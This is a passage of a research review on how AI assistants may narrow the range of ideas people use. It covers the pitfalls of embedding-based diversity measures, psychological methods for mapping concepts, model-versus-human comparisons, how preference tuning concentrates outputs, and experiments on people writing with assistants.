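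Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, changing only the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how unrelated the topics were. Then they checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. No measure responded to only one of the three changes. Mean pairwise distance worked fairly well on simulated data, but on real sentences its correlation with the correct order fell by about half. Graph Entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best overall.

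Their first recommendation is "Do not use Mean Pairwise Distance". This may be a little strong, since the measure did better with one of the other embedding models they tried, and they tested it on single sentences from an encyclopedia. Going back to counting shared words would be worse for comparing ideas. In tests on sets of short sentences, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that embedding measures identified the more diverse set more accurately than word-overlap measures did.

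### What else brings two texts together

Embeddings may not show whether two people are using the same concepts. In letters to the council, one person writes, "Doctors should screen every patient over 70 for loneliness," and another writes, "Doctors should stop treating every patient over 70 as though loneliness were an illness." An embedding may well place these sentences close together because they share a topic and most of their words, although the second writer rejects the first writer's view of loneliness as a medical problem. The sentences "The last bus goes at six" and "Nobody can get home from choir practice" share almost no words, but both writers blame transport.

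Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) conclude in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that embeddings may exaggerate the gap in diversity between people and models, because people word the same idea in many ways while a model words different ideas alike. In a task about fitness products, one person suggested "eating more fruits and vegetables daily to strengthen the body", and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day and named four kinds. The cosine similarity between their embeddings was only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both had sensors, tracking and an app. Deng and colleagues sort ideas into categories instead of comparing embeddings.

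The fruit example is a clear failure. The kettlebell example is more debatable, because both products could be seen as the same idea of putting sensors in gym equipment and connecting it to a phone. Whether 0.71 is too high depends on whether the researcher is counting products or the assumptions behind them, and the researcher has to make that choice whichever embedding is used.

Text length can also distort embedding-based measures of similarity. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum became more alike after December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, while liberals' comments on a sister forum changed far less. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) reanalyzed the same comments and found that the result mostly reflected their length. The embedding model places longer texts closer together whatever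 they are about. When Liu and Shu cut 20,000 long comments to their first 10 words, the average cosine similarity was 0.904. It was 0.968 when they kept the first 150 words, an increase eight times the size of the original finding.

The conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about the same length. Similarity fell while the comments were shrinking and levelled off when they stopped. The levelling-off showed up as a jump in a statistical model that was based on the assumption that similarity would keep falling.

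News has a similar effect. Comments in different discussions became more alike for a week or two around the time of 30 major political events, and the effect was gone by the sixth week. The comments became more alike because people were talking about the same thing. Once Liu and Shu removed each week's main topic, the remaining similarity hardly changed.

A common correction can reverse a result. Some models produce arrows that all point in roughly the same direction, so researchers subtract the average arrow and stretch what remains back to length 1. Liu and Shu tried this on stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers received a story idea from an AI. Before the correction, those writers' stories were more alike than the stories of people who worked alone. Afterwards, they appeared less alike. The assisted stories lay close to the average, so subtracting it left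 short arrows, and stretching those magnified small differences. Liu and Shu recommend leaving out the stretching and comparing only texts of similar length.

### Checking what a measure tracks

To find out whether a measure tracks ideas or wording, researchers can vary the two separately. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, tested two measures this way before applying them to programs from Kaggle, a site that hosts programming contests. Burtch wrote 25 programs, combining five approaches to a machine-learning problem with five conventions for naming variables. One measure compared embeddings from a model made for code, and the other compared the words and symbols in the text.

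| Pair of programs | Distance by embedding | Distance by words and symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Same approach, different names | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Different approach, same names | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The embedding measure grouped programs mainly by approach, while the text measure grouped them mainly by the names they used. If real programs move closer together only on the text measure, their wording has probably converged but their approaches have not.

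The council could do the same with five frames and five writing styles. This would be harder in prose than in code, where you can rename a variable without changing what the program does. A frame is partly a vocabulary, so replacing "patients" with "passengers" would lose the medical frame. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes a looser test that avoids this problem. People write two sets of answers, one with similar content and one with varied content, using different words throughout both. A good measure of content diversity should score the varied set higher.

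Passing such tests shows that a measure responds to large, tidy differences. To test whether it also detects a realistic change, the council could take letters that coders have already labelled and mix them in known proportions, first with 25 from each of the four frames, then with 70 from one and 10 from each of the others. The council should also run the measure on a comparison where nothing of interest differs. Liu and Shu did this by replacing each comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month. This preserved only the lengths, but it still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals.

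Having an AI reword people's ideas is another way to control for style. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, had AI rephrase people's product ideas in its own style to test whether polish explained why buyers preferred the AI's ideas, and found that it did not. The same method would be useful for studying diversity. If human ideas score as more similar to each other after an AI rephrases them, some of the apparent gap in diversity between human and AI ideas comes from style. Coders would need to confirm that the rephrasing left the ideas unchanged.

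### Asking people directly

A letter shows which frame its author chose to lead with, but little about which other frames the author could have used. Psychologists have several ways to study how people organise a subject without relying on what they happen to write. Researchers can use all of them to test AI users and non-users who have no access to an assistant during the test. Supervision would help, since online participants can paste the questions into a chatbot.

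Similarity judgements are the best-developed way to measure the range of people's concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 Americans and asked half about animals and half about politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and chose which of two others, such as a whale or a penguin, was more like it. Ten animals give 36 such pairs per target, and everyone saw each pair twice.

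People gave the same answer both times on 88% of pairs, so they were not guessing, but two different people agreed only about half the time. The researchers then used a statistical model to group people whose answers followed the same pattern. The model is biased toward few groups and allows for inconsistency in each person's answers. With up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 variants of each politician concept.

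Marti and colleagues used a method from ecology, based on counts of rare finds, to estimate how many variants their sample had missed. Its basic form squares the number of groups with one member, divides by twice the number of groups with two members, and adds the result to the number of groups found. For a sample of ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate is 10 + 16/4, or 14. They conclude that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 variants.

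That figure counts rare variants as much as common ones. They also report the chance that two random people share a variant, which was about 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. These probabilities are Simpson sums, so their reciprocals give the effective numbers of variants, roughly 1.4 to 7 for animals and 3 to 8 for politicians. People's concepts vary a lot, but for some animals most people hold the same one.

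In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered questions such as whether a finch is smart, and the numbers of variants were similar. Some of these differences may not be conceptual. Two people who disagree about whether Donald Trump is interesting may have the same concept of him but different opinions, or may mean different things by "interesting". Participants typically expected about two-thirds of people to agree with an answer, even when hardly anyone did. If people are this unaware of how much concepts vary, they probably wouldn't notice a decline in that variation.

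The data come from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so they are a rare baseline. A researcher could give AI users and non-users the same task today with words like "loneliness" or "fairness", then compare how likely two people in each group are to share a variant.

Asking everything twice is essential, because a group of inattentive people looks diverse. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, describe a task in which people choose which of 88 colours goes best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later choose again. A population is only conceptually diverse if people differ from one another by more than they differ from themselves. (Murthy and colleagues gave both tasks to language models as well.)

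Free association is a quick way to measure this range. People say the first words that come to mind when they hear "old age", and the researcher computes the effective number of responses in each group. The test is hard to prepare for or fake. But it only shows what comes to mind easily, which is just part of how someone thinks, and common phrases can dominate the responses.

In a sorting task, people put cards into piles that make sense to them. One card might say that the last bus leaves at six, another that Mrs Hill has stopped driving, and a third that Mrs Hill is often tired. Someone who groups the first two cards is thinking about a transport problem, while someone who groups the last two is thinking of Mrs Hill as a patient. Researchers can count how often two people put the same pair of cards together, then test whether AI users' piles are more alike than non-users' piles. But because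 researchers choose the cards, it is hard to detect a frame that the cards don't include.

Repertory grids avoid some of these problems. The psychologist George Kelly devised them in the 1950s to find the contrasts people use to tell things apart. An interviewer names three people, perhaps a widow who sees nobody, a hermit and a man in a busy care home, and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. One resident might answer "chose it, or had it happen to them", and another "ill or well". After several rounds, residents rate everyone on all the contrasts they have named. To compare AI users with non-users, the interviewer would give both groups the same names, and blind coders would sort the contrasts into types and compute the effective number of types. Of these methods, this one probably comes closest to measuring the conceptual framework itself, but each interview takes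 a long time, and coder agreement is again a problem.

Cultural consensus analysis, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, tests whether a group shares one set of answers. Suppose one person knows the shared answer to 80% of yes-or-no questions, another knows 50%, and both guess the rest. Both know the answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time and match by luck on half of the remaining 60%, so they should agree on 70% of questions. If a single answer key explains the agreement between all pairs of people, the group probably has one common model of the subject. If it doesn't, there may be several. A researcher could run the analysis separately on AI users and non-users to see whether a single key fits the users better. This comparison would miss changes in anything the questions don't cover.

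### Using a language model as the coder

Researchers increasingly label texts with a language model, which can label thousands of letters in an afternoon. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, used Claude Fable 5 to label the metaphors in their study. Su and colleagues warn that a model's judgements depend on the quality of the labels and the wording of the instructions. They add that human judges of diversity are expensive, can only handle small sets, and may be swayed by how well a text is written.

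If an AI assistant tends to treat loneliness as a medical matter, a similar model used to code letters may put an unusual one about loneliness as a calling under "mental health". Letters from people who work without an assistant probably include more unusual frames, so the model would remove more diversity from their group and hide the difference the study was looking for. Human coders should therefore check a random sample from each group and compare the model's errors between them.

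*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes a way to measure separate claims within a text using natural language inference models, which predict whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The table matches this and the other measures to the levels at which people can become alike.

| Level | Suitable measure | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Overlap of words and phrases; embeddings trained on style | Changes in length or topic look like changes in style |
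| Content | Coded lists of facts and proposals; inference models; embeddings compared at equal length | Texts on the same topic or in the same style look like the same proposal |
| Frames | Effective number of coded frames, from equal samples | The codebook splits or merges frames; a language model used as the coder files unfamiliar frames under familiar ones |
| Background assumptions | Similarity judgements, sorting tasks, repertory grids, consensus analysis | The researcher shares the assumption and never asks about it; careless answers look like diversity |
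| Style of reasoning | Coded structure of arguments; the relations by which people sort things | The task itself invites one style; a language model used as the coder may recast a story as a list of reasons |

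## How varied are the concepts that AI assistants offer?

If a hundred people ask an assistant about a lonely father, and its answers vary as much as a hundred neighbours' answers would, the assistant is unlikely to narrow the range of concepts people use. Researchers have given models and people the same tasks to compare how much their answers vary.

### Models and people on the same tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. In the first, they listed unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a fork or a pair of pants. In the second, they started from a given word, such as "snow", and wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each time adding the next word that came to mind. In the third, they tried to name ten nouns as unrelated to one another as possible. The main comparison used only seven of the models,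 each from a different company, so that similarities between models from the same company wouldn't make models in general look more alike than they are.

The models' answers were individually about as original as people's, but they resembled each other much more than people's answers did. The table gives the average distance between the embeddings of two models' answers, or of two people's. A higher number means more variety.

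| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 |
| Unusual uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |

The last row is a check on how much of the first row's gap comes from phrasing. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word uses, the gap between models and people shrank by about half, so phrasing probably accounts for much of the original gap but not all of it.

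Switching to another company's assistant would not have added much variety. The average distance between five models from Meta's Llama family was 0.441, compared with 0.445 between models from different companies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Unusual uses for a fork are also some way from a conceptual framework. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, came closer by giving ten small open models the word-colour task and the similarity judgements about animals and politicians. They simulated a population by asking each model many times. On colours, they scored how far the simulated people differed from one another beyond their own inconsistency. Real people scored 15.82 and every model scored lower. People's colours for "optimism" varied widely, for instance, while the models kept returning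 to a handful. (The word "skin" went the other way. People mostly chose light tones, and some models gave a wider range.)

On animals and politicians, two simulated people agreed no more often than two real people do. Real people's disagreements fall into groups, each with its own version of a concept, but most of the models' disagreements were inconsistencies that did not form such groups.

### Repeated answers to everyday requests

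In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) chose 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each from every model, reporting 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers was nearly as high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

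Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ, so a similarity of 0.8 doesn't by itself show that they repeat an idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. So there is real repetition, though less than the raw similarity scores suggest.

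When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors by content, they found that 90% of the answers from 43 of the original models compared time to a river. It is unclear whether this is narrower than the range people would offer, since people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus and Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small crowdsourced sample for comparison, but left it out because they suspected that a language model had written most of it.

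### Chatbots and web search

A model's answers could repeat the same ideas and still contain a wide range of facts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, wording each request in 200 ways. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the effective number of claims per topic, using samples matched on coverage. They compared the results with the same measure for the top 40 Google results on each topic.

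Every model offered a narrower range of claims than the web pages did. GPT-5 came closest, with an effective number of 2,621 against 3,110 for search. Search was therefore at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google.

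The difference is smaller than headlines about "knowledge collapse" might suggest, and the comparison doesn't reflect ordinary use, since hardly anyone reads forty search results or asks a chatbot the same thing 200 ways. If most people read only the first two results, a town that relies on Google might encounter fewer claims than one that relies on GPT-5. Many different claims can also share one frame. An answer could list thirty facts about screening, antidepressants and blood pressure that all treat loneliness as a medical matter.

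### Are newer models more varied?

Wright and colleagues found that the range of factual claims models make had grown over three years of releases in every family except Qwen, with some of the largest increases in the newest models.

The evidence on ideas suggests that models are becoming more alike or shows little change. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compares models from different companies over three years. The average distance between them fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but by only about 0.01 on Jiang and colleagues' everyday requests. If newer models write longer answers, that alone could explain part of these declines.

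Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and some older ones. They found an average within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the earlier result. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that different companies' models gave similar solutions to design briefs, and that the solutions leaned heavily towards digital technology.

These findings are compatible. A newer model's answer about a lonely father may contain more facts than an older model's but start from the same frame, and competitors' models may start from that frame too.

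### Whose outlook do the defaults resemble?

Wright and colleagues compared models' claims about a country's history and public figures with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English version more for five of eight countries and the local version more for none. The researchers asked in English, so the results show what an English-speaking user would get. They fit the older finding that GPT-3.5's survey answers were closest to those of people in rich Western democracies.

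Newer models, though, differ in outlook from the average person. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six companies a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On all four scales, the models' average was below that of 5,171 adults, and the models differed from one another less than the adults did. The gap was widest for "alive", meaning animate and intentional rather than mechanical and indifferent. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception, scoring close to the human average on the other three scales.

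A second survey covered 119 positions on human nature, society, knowledge and other topics. The models agreed with one another on about half of them, including that the social and political order is unjust and that people should live in harmony with nature. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3, both Chinese, endorsed collectivism. The survey has no human results for comparison, so we can't tell whether eight people picked at random would have agreed less. A questionnaire also doesn't show whether such positions affect the models' ordinary advice.

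GPT-4o's rootless trees are an example of an assumption that does reach the user. A botanist might have drawn the fungi that trade minerals with the roots, and a spiritual healer might have drawn trees passing each other gifts. Haghighi and colleagues also questioned four older chatbots and concluded that such alternatives can be in the training text but stay mostly hidden in the answers. If so, adding more varied text would not be enough to fix this.

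### Why the answers converge

Models from different companies resemble each other because developers take much of their training text from the same public web, often through shared archives such as Common Crawl, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out. Developers also use similar training methods. Jiang and colleagues suspect that some models have learned from text that other models wrote, but outsiders can't confirm this because companies keep their training data secret.

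Models vary less than people partly because they lose some of the variety in their training text when they select words. The shared text itself doesn't explain the difference, because people wrote most of it and it contains their variety. Suppose the text treats loneliness in old age as a medical problem 60% of the time and as a transport problem 40% of the time. A model that reproduced those shares would give a medical answer to 60 of every 100 people who asked and an answer about buses to the other 40.

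Lowering the temperature increases the share of answers that use the more common frame. Temperature T turns each probability p into p^(1/T), then rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, shares of 60% and 40% become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. As T approaches zero, everyone gets the medical answer. (This is a simplification, because real models apply temperature to tokens and not to whole frames.) But the models that Murthy and colleagues tested have default temperatures between 0.7 and 1, and at 0.7 the medical frame's share rises only from 60% to 64%. Jiang and colleagues found the repetition at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it must have another cause.

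Preference tuning, the part of post-training that uses people's or automatic graders' ratings, can have a much larger effect. Training gives each possible answer y a reward r(y), which is higher for answers that raters like. The aim is to raise the average reward without moving the model too far from its original probabilities p(y). A common method therefore chooses new probabilities p′(y) to maximise

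Σ p′(y) r(y) − β Σ p′(y) ln(p′(y) / p(y))

The second sum measures how far the new probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily training penalises the move. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β ln(p′(y) / p(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

p′(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

If the medical answer's reward is 1 higher than the transport answer's and β = 0.5, the odds of the medical frame rise from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 1.5 × exp(1/0.5) = 1.5 × 7.39 = 11.1. Its share rises from 60% to about 92%, and the effective number of frames, in the Simpson form, drops from 1.92 to 1.18.

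| Training | Medical | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 40% |
| Equal rewards | 60% | 40% |
| Medical reward higher by 1, β = 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Medical reward higher by 1, β = 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| Transport reward higher by 1, β = 0.5 | 17% | 83% |

The usual method of turning ratings into rewards takes a reward gap of 1 to mean that raters prefer the medical answer in about 73% of comparisons. Raters therefore favoured transport more than a quarter of the time, but it appears in only one answer in twelve. That reduction is fine if the transport answer is false, but strange if it is a reasonable answer that somewhat fewer people liked.

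Tuning leaves the shares of different answers unchanged if their rewards are equal, so narrowing depends on whether raters and reward models treat equally good answers equally. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to take in. If raters do this too, typical text will get a slightly higher reward whatever its quality. Suppose the extra reward is α ln p(y), which is higher for answers that the original model was already likely to give. Then exp(r(y)/β) becomes p(y)^(α/β), and the tuned probabilities are proportional to p(y)^(1 + α/β). If α and β are both 0.5, this squares the original probabilities and turns 60% into 69%, as lowering the temperature to 0.5 did. The medical frame can therefore gain share because it is more familiar, even if nobody thinks it is better.

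Reward models may also add distortions. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a large set, then compared the ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Some of this drop is expected, because answers are harder to rank once the obviously good and bad ones are removed. But a reward model that gives different scores to equally good answers will still create the kind of gap that the formula magnifies.

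Murthy and colleagues measured how much preference tuning narrows models by comparing pairs of related models, only one of which had been preference-tuned. Tuning lowered the colour score by about 0.5 on average, which is small beside the human score of 15.82, so most of the gap between models and people on that task must have other causes. On animals and politicians, tuning lowered the probability that a simulated population held more than one version of a concept by about 8 percentage points. Most of the models without preference tuning had already been trained on sample answers, which may have narrowed them too.

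Lopez-Sola and colleagues found a clearer change in one model, Llama 3.1 70B, which scored within the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive" before post-training and below it afterwards. They suggest that post-training explains why models in general give bleak answers, but a comparison of two versions of one model is limited evidence for such a broad claim. The finding also concerns the level of the scores more than how varied the answers are.

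### Can anyone widen the range?

Raising the temperature, the obvious remedy for uniform answers, mostly fails. Wenger and Kenett tried it for the published version of their study, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), and the answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish, according to Dolan's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (2026). This happens because temperature affects every token, so a setting high enough to bring back a rare frame also brings back rare words in the middle of ordinary sentences.

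Personas do little better. Murthy and colleagues told models to answer as people of various races, ages, home towns and jobs. This increased variety less than putting an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, or a sentence with its words shuffled, before the question. Murthy and colleagues suspect that demographic labels don't capture why people's concepts differ. These results also suggest that much of the variety these methods produce is noise.

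Longer instructions can change a model's outlook a lot. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care, more than half of the positions on their second survey moved. But several models moved in the same direction, so if everyone used the prompt, they would get a new shared default.

Asking for originality helps somewhat. Wenger and Kenett told models they were taking a creativity test and would receive $200 for the highest score. This raised the average distance on the unusual-uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. But telling models to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" also raised it, to 0.492. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. With the best one, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.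 The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

A better approach may be to ask for several answers at once. Schaeffer and colleagues found some evidence for this by accident, when 132 of the 750 metaphors about time came as a menu of options that nobody had asked for. The full set contained 37 different comparisons, and 26 of them appeared only in menus. Such a list shows readers rare frames, but it will usually include the comparison to a river too, and readers may all choose the same item.

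Letting a model consult web pages also widens the range of facts it offers. In Wright and colleagues' study, it raised the average effective number of claims from about 940 to about 1,600. The increase was larger for the United States than for most countries, probably because the researchers searched from there. The benefit also depends on people continuing to write web pages.

Developers could instead change what training rewards, for example by adding a bonus, −τ Σ p′(y) ln p′(y), for spreading probability over more answers. The tuned odds in the example then become exp(1/(β + τ)) × 1.5^(β/(β + τ)). With β and τ both at 0.5, the odds are 3.3, so the medical frame gets 77% of the answers instead of 92%. But a bonus like this rewards any difference, including differences in wording, so developers would need a good measure of ideas before they could reward variety in them. Jiang and colleagues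 recommend training-time solutions but, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, didn't test any.

### Capacity and default

One could object that a model isn't narrow if it can produce many frames on request. If asked for ten ways of looking at an old man's loneliness, an assistant will probably offer a wider range than most of his neighbours could, including the local bus service, his pension, the loss of his congregation and perhaps the idea that solitude is the proper work of old age.

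This is a good objection to some descriptions of the evidence. Most of these studies measure a model's default, meaning what it tends to produce when the request leaves the choice open, rather than its capacity, meaning everything it could produce with the right request. The hidden menu of metaphors shows that a model with a huge capacity can have a very concentrated default. In the town analogy, capacity is one resident's repertoire. A resident who could describe loneliness in fifty ways but told every caller to see a doctor would still leave a lot of people thinking about doctors.

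Capacity matters because it determines what a better prompt or product could bring out. If training had erased the transport frame, no prompt could recover it. The model probably still has it, so a company could have its assistant offer two or three frames before giving advice, without retraining the model.

But a general request for variety doesn't draw out all of that capacity. The unusual-uses test asks for creative answers, but different models give similar ones. A specific request works better, but someone has to think of the buses before she can ask how the timetable affects her father. The default's effect on a population therefore depends on how many people ask the open question and what they do with the answer.

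## Do people's ideas converge while they use an assistant?

An assistant's default only affects what people write if they keep it. For example, a resident can read an assistant's description of loneliness as a medical problem, disagree, and write to the council about buses instead. In experiments, people's work is usually more alike when they use an assistant than when they don't, but the size of the effect varies a lot.

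### The early experiments

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI tuned on human feedback. Writers had to request suggestions at least five times per assisted essay but could reject them all. They accepted about 70%, and roughly a third of the finished text came from the model.

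To compare content, Padmakumar and He had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the lists overlapped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between essays on the same topic was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. It came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, while the text people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

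This fits the evidence that preference tuning makes models less varied. But GPT-3's increase was about a third of InstructGPT's, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small effect from an untuned model. Also, the overlap measure counts shared words, and the model that wrote the summaries may have described different arguments in similar words.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports a larger experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some had no help, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories. Stories by writers offered up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by writers who had no help. Usefulness here meant being suitable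 for the audience and publishable. The writers who scored lowest on a creativity test, which asked them to name unrelated words, gained the most.

The assisted stories were also closer to the average story in their group, by 0.87 points on a 100-point similarity scale for writers offered one idea and 0.72 for those offered up to five. Doshi and Hauser express these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range among unassisted stories. Those percentages are not very reliable, because a range depends entirely on the two most extreme stories. Liu and Shu's reanalysis processed the embeddings differently and reversed the result, which is another reason for caution. There is clearer evidence that writers used the ideas they received, since their stories were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than unassisted stories were.

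These two experiments compared texts by different people but didn't measure whether each person's own ideas had become less varied. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) had people list as many ideas as they could in eight minutes. One task was to make a stuffed toy more fun to play with, and another was to imagine what would happen if a great fog hid everything about people except their feet. The 33 participants in the analysis used ChatGPT for half the tasks. For the rest, they used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts for creative work, such as "Turn it upside down".

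People produced about 15% more ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards, and each person's ideas fell into 27% more categories. Measured by embedding distance, each person's ideas were about equally varied with either tool. But different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT, with an average distance from the group's centre of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for the cards. This resembles the town where everyone learned about digital exclusion, in that each person's ideas covered a wider range but overlapped more with other people's.

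The hand-coded results are less clear. Coders who didn't know which tool people had used sorted all 1,271 ideas into 181 categories. With ChatGPT, participants averaged 0.74 ideas that nobody else had, compared with 0.97 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 33 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of unusual ideas. The embedding results may also partly reflect ChatGPT's phrasing.

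### Better work, less varied collections

An assistant's suggestions can improve each person's work and also make the collection less varied. If GPT-4 suggests a good plot twist to one writer, it may well suggest a similar one to the next, so both stories improve but become more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using the assistant but readers get a narrower range of stories.

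The most extreme example comes from brainstorming. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung in which each participant submitted one idea, such as a gift or a toy made from household objects. Lee and Chung had found that ChatGPT made individual ideas more creative. But when people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users had overlapping concepts, according to Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", HR Dive reports. The ideas from people who worked without AI were all unique.

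The toy task was unusually striking, but ChatGPT users' ideas were less varied across all five experiments. The exact percentages depend on how broadly the researchers define a shared concept and on group size. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that Lee and Chung designed the tasks to measure individual creativity, not group diversity.

People's writing can also converge towards one culture's style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 Indian and American participants to write about their own cultural practices and values, with or without autocomplete. The suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western patterns, and Indians had to do more work than Americans to get a similar benefit from them. The researchers call this "concrete evidence of AI colonialism". That is a large claim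 to base on one experiment, and the main result is about writing style, which can change without affecting what someone believes about their culture.

Experiments with participants from only one country could miss a narrowing of the differences between countries. Suppose equal numbers of Indian and American writers each have a variance of 1 on some scale, and the groups' averages are 2 points apart. The combined variance is then 1 + (2/2)² = 2. If an assistant moves the Indian average halfway towards the American one, the combined variance falls to 1 + (1/2)² = 1.25, even though the variance within each group is still 1. A researcher who tested only Americans would find no change.

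### AI-edited essays and AI-generated products

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, compared 6,875 essays on car-free cities and the US Electoral College, far more than the early experiments did. No student in the study used an assistant. Instead, the researchers used a script to send each of 1,375 existing student essays to GPT-5-mini three times, with a different instruction each time, such as "Please improve the following essay". They also had the model write 1,375 essays from scratch. GPT-5 then scored every essay on features such as the depth of its argument and how well its paragraphs connected.

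On these scores taken together, the average AI-edited essay was much closer to the average AI-written essay than to the average student essay. Differences in how well the essays held together also shrank. When the AI was simply asked to improve the essay, the weakest third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale and the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12, so the gap between them almost disappeared. The variance of this score fell by 68% to 78% across the three instructions. Teachers would probably welcome having fewer disjointed essays, but they might regret the change in the 34 essays with the most original structure, whose average originality score fell from 2.86 to 2.05.

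Inoshita and colleagues also report that the essays' perspectives did not become more uniform. They scored each essay on how many viewpoints it contained and how well it combined them, then looked at how much the scores varied between essays. This doesn't show whether the students' essays kept a wide range of viewpoints. If the model added the same counterargument to half the essays, the scores would vary more even though the essays had come to share an argument. Real students might also reject some of the edits, or accept more of them over a long conversation.

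Terwiesch and colleagues' July 2026 study of product ideas mostly compares people's ideas with ideas AI generated on its own. The researchers took 200 ideas for student products from a 2021 business course and had GPT-4 generate 200 more. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 ideas that potential customers most wanted to buy, but its ideas were much more similar to one another. When a model rephrased all 400 ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap in diversity remained, so writing style explains only a small part of the gap.

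They also analysed data from three other studies. Besides pairwise similarity and closeness to the set's centre, they measured the average link length in the shortest network connecting all the ideas. The AI ideas were less varied on every measure in every comparison, so the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of formula. But all three formulas use embeddings, so any errors in how the embeddings represent ideas could affect all of them.

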